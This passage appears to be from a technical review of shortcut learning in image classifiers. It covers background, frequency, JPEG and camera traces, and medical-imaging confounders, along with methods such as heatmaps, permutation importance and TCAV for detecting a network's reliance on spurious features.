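Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on other conflicts. One test used pictures that combined the coarse detail of one object with the fine detail of another. The models again differed from people and from one another. People chose the object in the coarse detail 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. Coarse and fine detail don't correspond exactly to shape and texture, because fine detail also includes sharp outlines.

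Telling these three models which level of detail to use changed their choices by at most 14 percentage points. The same kind of instruction worked almost perfectly when an object conflicted with a word printed over it. Several of the features whose use instructions had little effect on were hard to read from the image network's output, so the language model may have received too little information about them to follow the instruction.

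## Shortcuts found in real image collections

In real collections, the label can correlate with the scenery, the camera or the settings used to save the file, as well as with the object's texture and shape, and a network can learn any of these. A network may contain information about the camera without using it to classify, just as networks that classified by texture still contained information about shape. The network uses the camera information only if its answers change when the camera changes and the object stays the same.

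### Backgrounds

Researchers created the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, so the dataset can't show how much networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on scenery. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested that reliance by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. With the most damaging backgrounds the researchers could find, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of images despite being able to classify the objects. But the researchers chose each image's background to fool a particular network, so the figure is weak evidence of how ordinary changes of scene affect accuracy.

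Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used a fixed rule instead, pasting 100 examples of each of eight kinds of object onto each of eight kinds of background. The objects and backgrounds came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Twenty ImageNet classifiers then labelled the resulting images. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey.

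| Object | Sky | Clouds | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Car | −12.1 | −12.1 | −9.4 | −14.6 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

The object is the same in every column, so the classifiers' decisions clearly depend on the background for airplanes, but hardly at all for dogs. What the networks learned is less clear from the table. If they had learned to treat sky as evidence of an airplane, one might expect them to classify airplanes more accurately on sky than on grey, but they did slightly worse. The drop in accuracy may come mainly from backgrounds with buildings, which favour some other answer.

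Li then looked for the pairing that made the 20 classifiers least accurate overall, with a different background for each object. On new photographs, this pairing lowered the average accuracy of 14 other classifiers to 43.7%, from 50.3% for random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. These 14 had passed a control for the effect of pasting, in which Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph and their number of correct answers changed by at most 8 in 800. Most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion.

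Cutting and pasting can also reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, marked which patches belonged to the bird in 287 Waterbirds images and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. They used another network to fill in the holes left by the birds, and pasted each bird onto a randomly chosen background during training. When the training set contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, background swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 33.4% under standard training to 92.2%. The method requires someone to know that the background is the problem, and it can't remove a shortcut that lies on the object.

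They also tested large pretrained models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background. Some of these errors may be unrelated to backgrounds, since CLIP's overall accuracy was only 60% and the dataset's division into waterbirds and landbirds is unusual.

### A few frequencies can be enough

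Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a shadow across a wall, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Researchers can remove some of these frequencies and test whether a network can still classify the image.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose when each one was removed. With only the top 5% of frequencies kept, an 18-layer ResNet still recognised 80% of the zebras, compared with 96% in the complete pictures.

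This shows that a few frequencies are enough, but the network might use much more when it is given the whole image. Wang and colleagues also applied the zebra filter to images of the other nine classes, and the network labelled 12% of them "zebra". With the filter for container ships, it recognised 54% of the ships and labelled 19% of the other images "container ship". The researchers count a class as having a frequency shortcut when both rates are high.

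Data augmentation changed these shortcuts without reliably removing them. AutoAugment, a set of image changes chosen by an automatic search, lowered recognition of filtered zebras to 26% and of filtered container ships to 18%. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, lowered recognition of the zebras to 16% but raised recognition of the ships to 88%. Training on images with painted styles in place of their original textures created a new shortcut for Siamese cats. The network recognised 98% of the filtered cats but also labelled 55% of the other filtered images as cats.

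The researchers tested whether the shortcuts matter out of distribution by showing the networks drawings, sculptures and toys of related things. For a horse, "zebra" counted as the correct answer. The ResNet gave that answer for only 3% of horses, while its average accuracy over the ten classes was 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that it relied on stripes and had not learned the animal's shape. However, a network that had learned both shape and stripes well might also choose another label for a horse, which has no stripes.

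In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) tested groups of frequencies together, which made the search fast enough to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes and revealed shortcuts that the earlier method had missed. In the most extreme case, an 18-layer ResNet recognised 94% of window screens from about 5% of the frequencies but only 66% from the complete images. This suggests that the other frequencies often led the network to a wrong answer. But this study's criterion, unlike the earlier one, has no check for false positives, so a network that labelled every grid-like filtered image "window screen" would also meet it.

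Classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs and on images with noise, blur or bad weather, which preserve much of the texture. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. As with the stars and moons, a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass an out-of-distribution test that leaves the shortcut feature intact.

### Tissue, textiles and terrain

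All of these tests used pictures of objects. Tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces have no distinctive outline, and the evidence for the label is in fine patterns spread across the image. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained on such images often rely instead on the lowest frequencies, which carry shading, camera effects and other background properties.

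Researchers first trained a ResNet-50 on complete images, then removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images. The lowest band contributed 28% to accuracy on terrain images and 24% on tissue images. This shows that the network's decisions depended on that band, though a network may also fail because its training included no such altered images.

Their second experiment avoids that problem by removing the lowest frequencies from the training images as well as the test images and training new networks from scratch. Accuracy on images from the same source rose by up to 10%, when it should have fallen if those frequencies had been the best evidence available. On tissue images, the ResNet-50 went from 84% to 88%, only two points below a network twelve times its size that others had pretrained on tissue images.

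So a simple feature can lower even in-distribution accuracy, as Shah and colleagues had found with artificial data. But the lowest frequencies also include each picture's average brightness and colour, so removing them makes the images more uniform. That might explain the result without any shortcut, by making training easier.

The largest out-of-distribution gain, up to 40%, came from images with artificial fog. Fog consists mostly of low frequencies, and Şirin and colleagues removed the low frequencies after adding the fog, so they also removed part of it. The gain therefore reflects both a better network and a cleaner test image. On blurred images, which lose fine detail, some results improved and others got worse. In a more realistic test, on photographs of rabbits, flowers and other objects in surroundings that were missing from the training set, the best gain was 8%.

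Whether removing low frequencies helps also depends on the images and the model. On galaxy and satellite images, it lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy under corruption by 3% to 7%. On terrain images, it raised the accuracy of DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, by up to 1.5%, but sharply lowered CLIP's accuracy. CLIP relied heavily on the low frequencies, and the remaining frequencies didn't give it enough information to classify the terrain.

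### Traces of cameras and files

A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail. The quality setting determines how much, and people often can't see the difference. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines whether 47 pretrained image networks encode these differences.

Their first test measured what information the representations contain. A linear classifier predicted which of six JPEG settings the researchers had used, with accuracy that could exceed 80% for vision-language networks such as CLIP. In the camera test, they covered the central 95% of each picture to hide clues from the subject, since people may photograph birds and kitchens with different equipment. From the visible edges, a linear classifier using the vision-language networks' representations identified the camera's manufacturer from nine options more than 20% of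 the time, and in some cases more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

The second test measured how JPEG traces affect a network's decisions. Ramos and colleagues labelled each test image by its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar representations. In one condition, the training images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all other training images had a different one. In the opposite condition, the wrong classes shared the test image's setting and the correct class did not. For sensitive networks, accuracy differed considerably between the two conditions. When the settings varied at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal, so JPEG traces affect accuracy mainly when they correlate with the labels.

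The camera had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. They gave a network one photograph and tested whether it could find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. Some networks almost always succeeded when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the matching photograph, but their accuracy could fall below 85% when the rest came from the same type as the given photograph.

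### Where the traces come from

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks learn these traces because the traces predict labels in the training data. The paper measures this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. The value for JPEG setting and class was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet collection and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks pretrained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because both values are small and the collections and training recipes differ in other ways.

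So they strengthened the link themselves. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, then saved a chosen share of the class's images with that setting and each of the rest with a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images. As the share grew, accuracy rose on test images with the same link between setting and class, and the JPEG setting had more influence on which images the network treated as similar. On the original test images, weak links did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but strong ones did.

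The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera used, although the researchers had changed only the JPEG settings. Apparently, the networks had become more sensitive to fine pixel traces in general.

A network can also detect a trace in its earlier layers and discard it in later ones. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, a classifier predicted the JPEG setting more accurately from each successive block of layers up to the third of five, and less accurately after that. In a network trained with a strong link, accuracy kept improving through the last block, so testing only an early layer would not have revealed the difference.

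For camera data, Stojnić and colleagues used LAION, a collection of web images with captions. About 40 million of the images they examined still included the camera's record of its settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for instance, that football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then selected three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between topic and camera data, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained a CLIP-style network on each.

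The network trained with the strongest link was the least accurate and the most easily misled by the type of camera. The change in the data had a clearer effect on the networks' decisions than on how well a linear classifier could predict camera data from their representations.

### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on networks with the natural link. The first blurred training images, changed their colours and turned some grey. The second added one linear layer after a trained network's representation. They trained a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and at the same time trained the layer to make that prediction fail while keeping its output close to the original representation.

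The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. The gaps are differences in percentage points between favourable and misleading conditions, as in the nearest-neighbour and paired-photograph tests.

| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted (%) | Camera maker predicted (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | JPEG gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
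| Added layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

With both remedies, the JPEG gap nearly disappeared, although a classifier could still predict the setting more accurately than the 17% expected from guessing. The added layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the effect of the camera. Ordinary accuracy fell by up to 1.7 points. The first row shows that even when the researchers arranged the settings to mislead this network as much as possible, the effect was still under three points.

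Altering the training images also raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Fewer camera traces may have helped, but the classifier may also have relied less on texture, as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

JPEG settings are a shortcut that people can name. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network.

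1. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat".
2. They adjusted the pixels very slightly until a trained network answered "cat".
3. They labelled the picture "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

The new network was trained only on pictures that looked mislabelled, but it classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in normal images. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the pixels can reverse them.

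A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that visible evidence for the new label, introduced with the changes, fully explains the result. This version always used the next class on the list instead of a random one, so every dog got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would then systematically mislabel normal images. The network trained on this version still labelled 43.7% of normal images correctly.

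Later work narrowed the claim. In responses that *Distill* published in 2019, Gabriel Goh found that visible features could explain part of the result with random classes, but not the second version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that fooled one network but not others, and networks trained on the altered images learned nothing useful about normal images. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, and suggested that these features are shortcuts specific to supervised training.

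The experiment shows that networks can learn from such patterns when nothing else in the training set predicts the label, but not how much an ordinary classifier depends on them for ordinary pictures. These patterns also differ from frequency shortcuts. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, networks withstood adversarial changes better on classes with strong frequency shortcuts than on other classes.

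### Hospitals and scanners

Medical studies usually report the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both systems reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital.

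A separate network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays, but this shows only that the images contain the information. To test whether the diagnosis depended on it, the researchers selected training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at the third hospital as at the first two. When the rates differed tenfold, its scores rose at the first two hospitals but not at the third.

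Badgeley and colleagues (2019) predicted the scanner model from hip X-rays with a perfect score, and fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. When they balanced the fracture rate across patient characteristics and hospital procedures, including the scanner, the AUROC for fractures fell to 0.52, close to guessing. This drop was the evidence of a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts in medical images, mixes up the two kinds of evidence by citing the study as a case of scanner identity predicting fractures with perfect accuracy.

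Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained on such collections scored almost perfectly on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks had used, among other things, text markers at the edges of the X-rays.

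Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, a task with no plausible intended feature. The networks did surprisingly well, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*. They may have used differences in X-ray equipment and marks from the clinical site as clues. When the researchers tried to remove such clues, the networks used others.

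A knee doesn't show what someone drinks, so the predictions must have depended on indirect clues. Beer drinking may be correlated with sex or body weight, which can affect a knee's appearance, so the clues need not have come from a fault in the equipment. The experiment is a warning against treating a successful prediction as a medical discovery, but it doesn't show that a network trained to detect arthritis would use the same clues.

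### Demographic shortcuts

Networks can also predict a patient's sex, age or recorded race from medical images. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) found that disease classifiers whose representations encoded these attributes more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between demographic groups. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that a particular classifier used the attribute. Methods that removed demographic shortcuts narrowed the differences in error rates at the original hospitals, but often not at new ones.

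In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) measured encoding and dependence in the same networks. They selected chest X-rays so that a patient's sex matched the presence of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 95% of the training images. One test set reversed this link. They did the same with an artificial image filter in retinal scans and with line thickness in handwritten digits.

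Each network had one part of its representation for the diagnosis and another for the shortcut feature. "Rebalancing" means showing the rare combinations more often during training. The other two remedies add a penalty meant to separate the parts. One penalty is based on distance correlation, a measure of dependence, and the other on the difference between the parts' distributions. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

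| Images and training method | Shortcut feature predicted from the diagnostic part (%) | AUROC, original test | AUROC, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, standard | 85 | 79 | 46 |
| Chest X-rays, rebalancing | 67 | 88 | 84 |
| Chest X-rays, rebalancing and distance correlation | 54 | 88 | 85 |
| Retinal scans, standard | 84 | 99 | 74 |
| Retinal scans, rebalancing and distribution penalty | 96 | 99 | 93 |
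| Digits, standard | 80 | 96 | 88 |
| Digits, rebalancing and distribution penalty | 98 | 98 | 97 |

On chest X-rays, rebalancing alone made the diagnosis almost as robust as the best combination did, although the diagnostic part still contained a lot of information about sex. In the retinal scans and digits, the shortcut feature was easier to predict after the last method than after standard training, but the classifiers performed much better when the shortcut's link to the label reversed. The distribution penalty doesn't require the two parts to be independent, since two identical copies would satisfy it perfectly.

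These networks are unusual because Müller and Berens also trained them to predict the shortcut feature and limited the whole representation to four numbers. The results are still a clear counterexample to the idea that a classifier depends on everything that can be read from its representation. The drop from 79 to 46 on X-rays with the link reversed shows the risk to a hospital more directly.

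## How reliance on a shortcut is detected

Müller and Berens could reverse the link between sex and diagnosis because they already suspected that their networks used it. An auditor who suspects a feature can change it and see whether the network's answers change. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor has to search for candidate features first, and most search methods give weaker evidence.

### Testing a suspected shortcut

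A conflict test compares a classifier's accuracy on images where the suspected feature agrees with the label to its accuracy on images where it doesn't. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on the in-distribution Waterbirds test and 60.0% on its worst group. Suppose that group is the waterbirds on land. The accuracies below for the other three groups are invented, but they give the same 97.3% average.

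| Group | Share of training images (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0 | 99.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0 | 95.0 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8 | 80.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 60.0 |

A simple reliance score is the accuracy lost when the background stops matching the bird, averaged over the two kinds of bird:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(99.5 - 80.0) + (95.0 - 60.0)\big] \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

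The subtraction matters because even a network that doesn't use the background will misclassify some waterbirds on land, for instance when the bird is hard to see.

Marty and colleagues shuffled a feature among the test images. The resulting drop in accuracy is called the feature's permutation importance. Auditors usually average it over many shuffles, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 100. If we shuffle the backgrounds in an in-distribution Waterbirds test set, 74% of each kind of bird end up on land. The example network then classifies 94.5% of landbirds and 69.1% of waterbirds correctly. Its overall accuracy falls by 8.7 points to 88.6%, so the background's permutation importance is 8.7 points.

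| Classifier | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Reliance score (points) | Drop after shuffling backgrounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 97.3 | 27 | 8.7 |
| Network with 97.3% accuracy in every group | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Background rule | 95.0 | 100 | 32.1 |

Average accuracy can't distinguish the first two networks, because only 5% of the images have a conflicting background. Permutation importance can also miss the difference if the auditor uses the balanced test set. Each kind of bird already appears equally often on both backgrounds in that set, so shuffling the backgrounds leaves the proportions unchanged on average, and accuracy drops by about zero for all three classifiers.

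Permutation importance has two other weaknesses, both also reported in other fields. If two features carry the same information, shuffling one may do little harm because the model can use the other, as *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) notes. Shuffling can also create combinations that never occur in nature, as *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes for astronomical data. Both problems affect photographs. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) shuffles 16-by-16-pixel squares among images, one position at a time. A network that recognises water from dozens of such squares would probably lose little accuracy when any one is shuffled, and each shuffled square leaves a visible seam.

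If the suspected feature can be added to an image, as a hospital's tag can be added to an X-ray, researchers can test for reliance on it more directly. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take images that the model does not assign to the class associated with the tag, add the tag, and measure the share that switch to that class, which they call the spurious score.

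### Heatmaps and the horse pictures

Without a suspect, an auditor can start from a heatmap, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the network's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of a class and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

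$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes 6 to the first input and 2 to the second. The pixel scores add up to the original class score.

In one study, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. For a horse picture, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

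The heatmap suggested a shortcut, and editing the pictures confirmed it. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's face and couldn't answer without seeing it.

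Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which treats them as a network of neighbours and looks for tightly connected parts.
4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces, to find classes with clearly separate groups, and show these to a person.

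For horses, this gave four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in portrait images, and tags in landscape images. It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the borders of non-square ones. The padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

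A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels matters. The aeroplane network might have used the padding's colour, its smoothness or both. In *When Less Is More*, Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) looked for such properties by compression. They trained a network to simplify pictures so that they took fewer bits to encode but a classifier could still learn the task from them. When the label was the direction of stripes laid over CIFAR-10 images, little more than the tips of the vertical stripes remained. As with the frequency filters, a classifier trained on the full pictures may use more than what remains in the simplified ones.

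### Concepts and failing subgroups

Concept tests describe a classifier's evidence in words that people choose, such as "stripes" or "hospital tag". In the best-known one, TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, the auditor collects pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't. A linear classifier trained to separate their representations gives a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. The test result is the share of a class's images for which a small step along $v$ would raise the class score $s_k$:

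$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{x \text{ in class } k : \nabla_h s_k(x) \cdot v > 0\}}{\#\{x \text{ in class } k\}}$$

The auditor has to think of the concept before testing for it. A later method, ACE, finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. This can reveal concepts the auditor hadn't thought of, but it can miss a camera trace spread over the whole picture, because the trace doesn't form a segment.

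Subgroup discovery starts from the classifier's mistakes. Some methods look for clusters of images with high error rates in the network's representation, and others search recorded information such as the hospital or the patient's age. On Waterbirds, such a search might return a cluster of misclassified mallards and puffins. Someone still has to notice that they are all on land, and to rule out other explanations, such as the birds being small or partly hidden. (Some methods retrain the classifier on the inferred groups without naming the cause.)

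### Mapping several shortcuts in one dataset

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) combines heatmaps with a search for subgroups. The method needs labels for an attribute that someone already suspects, such as the background. It can then find where the related evidence lies and whether it takes several forms. The paper proposes using subgroup discovery to suggest candidate attributes.

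The method compares three models with the same architecture: the audited classifier, a reference classifier trained on balanced groups, and a model trained to predict the attribute. For Waterbirds, the audited classifier learned from 9,800 images with matching backgrounds and 200 with conflicting ones. The other two models learned from 2,500 images from each group.

1. Compute each model's heatmap for an image, divide it into a grid and rank the cells by importance. Call the rankings $u$ for the audited classifier, $v$ for the attribute model and $w$ for the reference.
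2. Subtract from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear formula can predict from $w$. The correlation between the remainders is the shortcut score. It is high if the audited classifier and the attribute model share a pattern that the reference doesn't explain.
3. Compute a task score in the same way, by comparing $u$ with $w$ after removing what $v$ predicts.
4. Split each correlation into contributions from the $R$ grid cells. If $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the standardised remainders in cell $i$, the correlation is $\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_i z_{1,i}z_{2,i}$. The positive terms form a shortcut map and a task map for the image.
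5. Find eight recurring patterns in the maps of all the images, and describe each image as a mixture of them.

Achara and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. It averaged over the whole dataset, so it could mix different shortcuts together.

The gap between the best and worst groups in the audited Waterbirds classifiers was 24 points for a ResNet-50 and 42 for a vision transformer, compared with 3 and 6 for the reference classifiers. The task maps concentrated on the centre of the picture, where the birds usually are, while the shortcut maps were more spread out. On chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute, the task maps highlighted the lungs, and the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs.

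The researchers then tested whether the patterns help an auditor find errors. They measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images, used these rates to rank the other half by risk, and inspected the riskiest fifth. A random fifth would contain 20% of the errors on average. The table compares the pattern-based ranking with a ranking by the task score alone, which treats a low score as a sign of risk.

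| Errors found (%) | Patterns, transformer | Task score, transformer | Patterns, ResNet-50 | Task score, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 63.5 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 63.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 57.1 | 60.8 | 40.2 | 43.0 |
| Waterbirds | 48.1 | 46.2 | 73.8 | 79.5 |
| Tissue samples | 43.4 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 53.6 |
| Skin lesions | 40.2 | 44.2 | 31.5 | 34.5 |

The simpler ranking found more errors than the patterns did in nine of ten cases. A variant of the patterns that also used the negative terms usually did slightly better than the simpler ranking. But those terms mark disagreement between the models, so they don't show where a shortcut is. The patterns are therefore more useful for describing failures than for finding them.

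Tests of whether the audited classifiers used the mapped regions gave mixed results. Covering the eighth of each Waterbirds picture with the highest task values lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 points for random cells. Covering shortcut cells raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between groups. The gap should have narrowed if those cells held most of the misleading evidence. Perhaps enough background remained visible elsewhere to mislead the classifier.

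Intervening inside the network worked better. Weakening its features at the shortcut locations narrowed the gap by about 5 points in both architectures. Strengthening the features at the task locations as well narrowed the transformer's gap by 9.7 points, to about 32, still far above the reference's 6. The maps capture some of the reliance on backgrounds but miss much of it. On tissue and skin images, where the attribute was the image's source, weakening the shortcut locations alone didn't reliably help. Differences in staining or scanners can affect every pixel, so there is no specific location to weaken.

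### Shortcuts inherited from a pretrained model

Many classifiers consist of a large network pretrained without task labels and a small final layer trained on labelled images. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that such a classifier can inherit a shortcut from the pretrained network.

One test used PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images, to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from two collections. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6%. The classifier made no errors on one collection, but in the other it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients. To find out why, the researchers split the similarity between two images' representations into contributions from pairs of regions. Two X-rays of infected patients counted as similar largely because both had text on them. This analysis didn't require the diagnostic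 classifier or a record of where the X-rays came from.

General-purpose networks had similar problems. CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks similarly, partly because both had a logo in the corner. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every test image. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks pretrained on images alone, responded to the people in fishing photographs and hardly to the fish. On a test set with balanced classes and a person in every picture, accuracy at naming fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Those pictures may also have been harder in other ways, but the accuracy of a network trained with labels generally changed less across these tests.

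Kauffmann and colleagues blame the pretraining methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the photograph is enough to match them. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text and faces are often useful for this. A shortcut still arises only if people are correlated with particular fish in the labelled data, but a weak correlation may be enough when the representation contains little information about the fish.

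In one test, a simple detector of manufacturing defects compared each image with pictures of intact products. After a switch to a better method of resizing images, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the detector had relied on fine pixel noise that the better method removed.

### How often explanations miss a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on models in which they had planted shortcuts. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. The shortcut was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as using the shortcut if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts.

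Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the model used it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between these heatmaps and an ideal heatmap showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For normal models, which did not use the tag, the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a model uses it. All the heatmap methods had trouble with the blurred background.

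TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the results for normal and shortcut models looked alike.

In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who didn't know about a possible shortcut gave a model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 with none. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject it. Among those who did know, only the group given TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median of 2.

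These results seem to conflict with the discovery of the horse tag, which nobody had suspected, partly because the studies inspected different kinds of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined all the horse pictures, including those with tags, whereas Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown shortcut by computing explanations for images without it, where a heatmap couldn't highlight it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The negative result is most convincing for features such as blur, which people may not recognise as a cue even when the heatmap covers the right area.

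### Information that the classifier doesn't use

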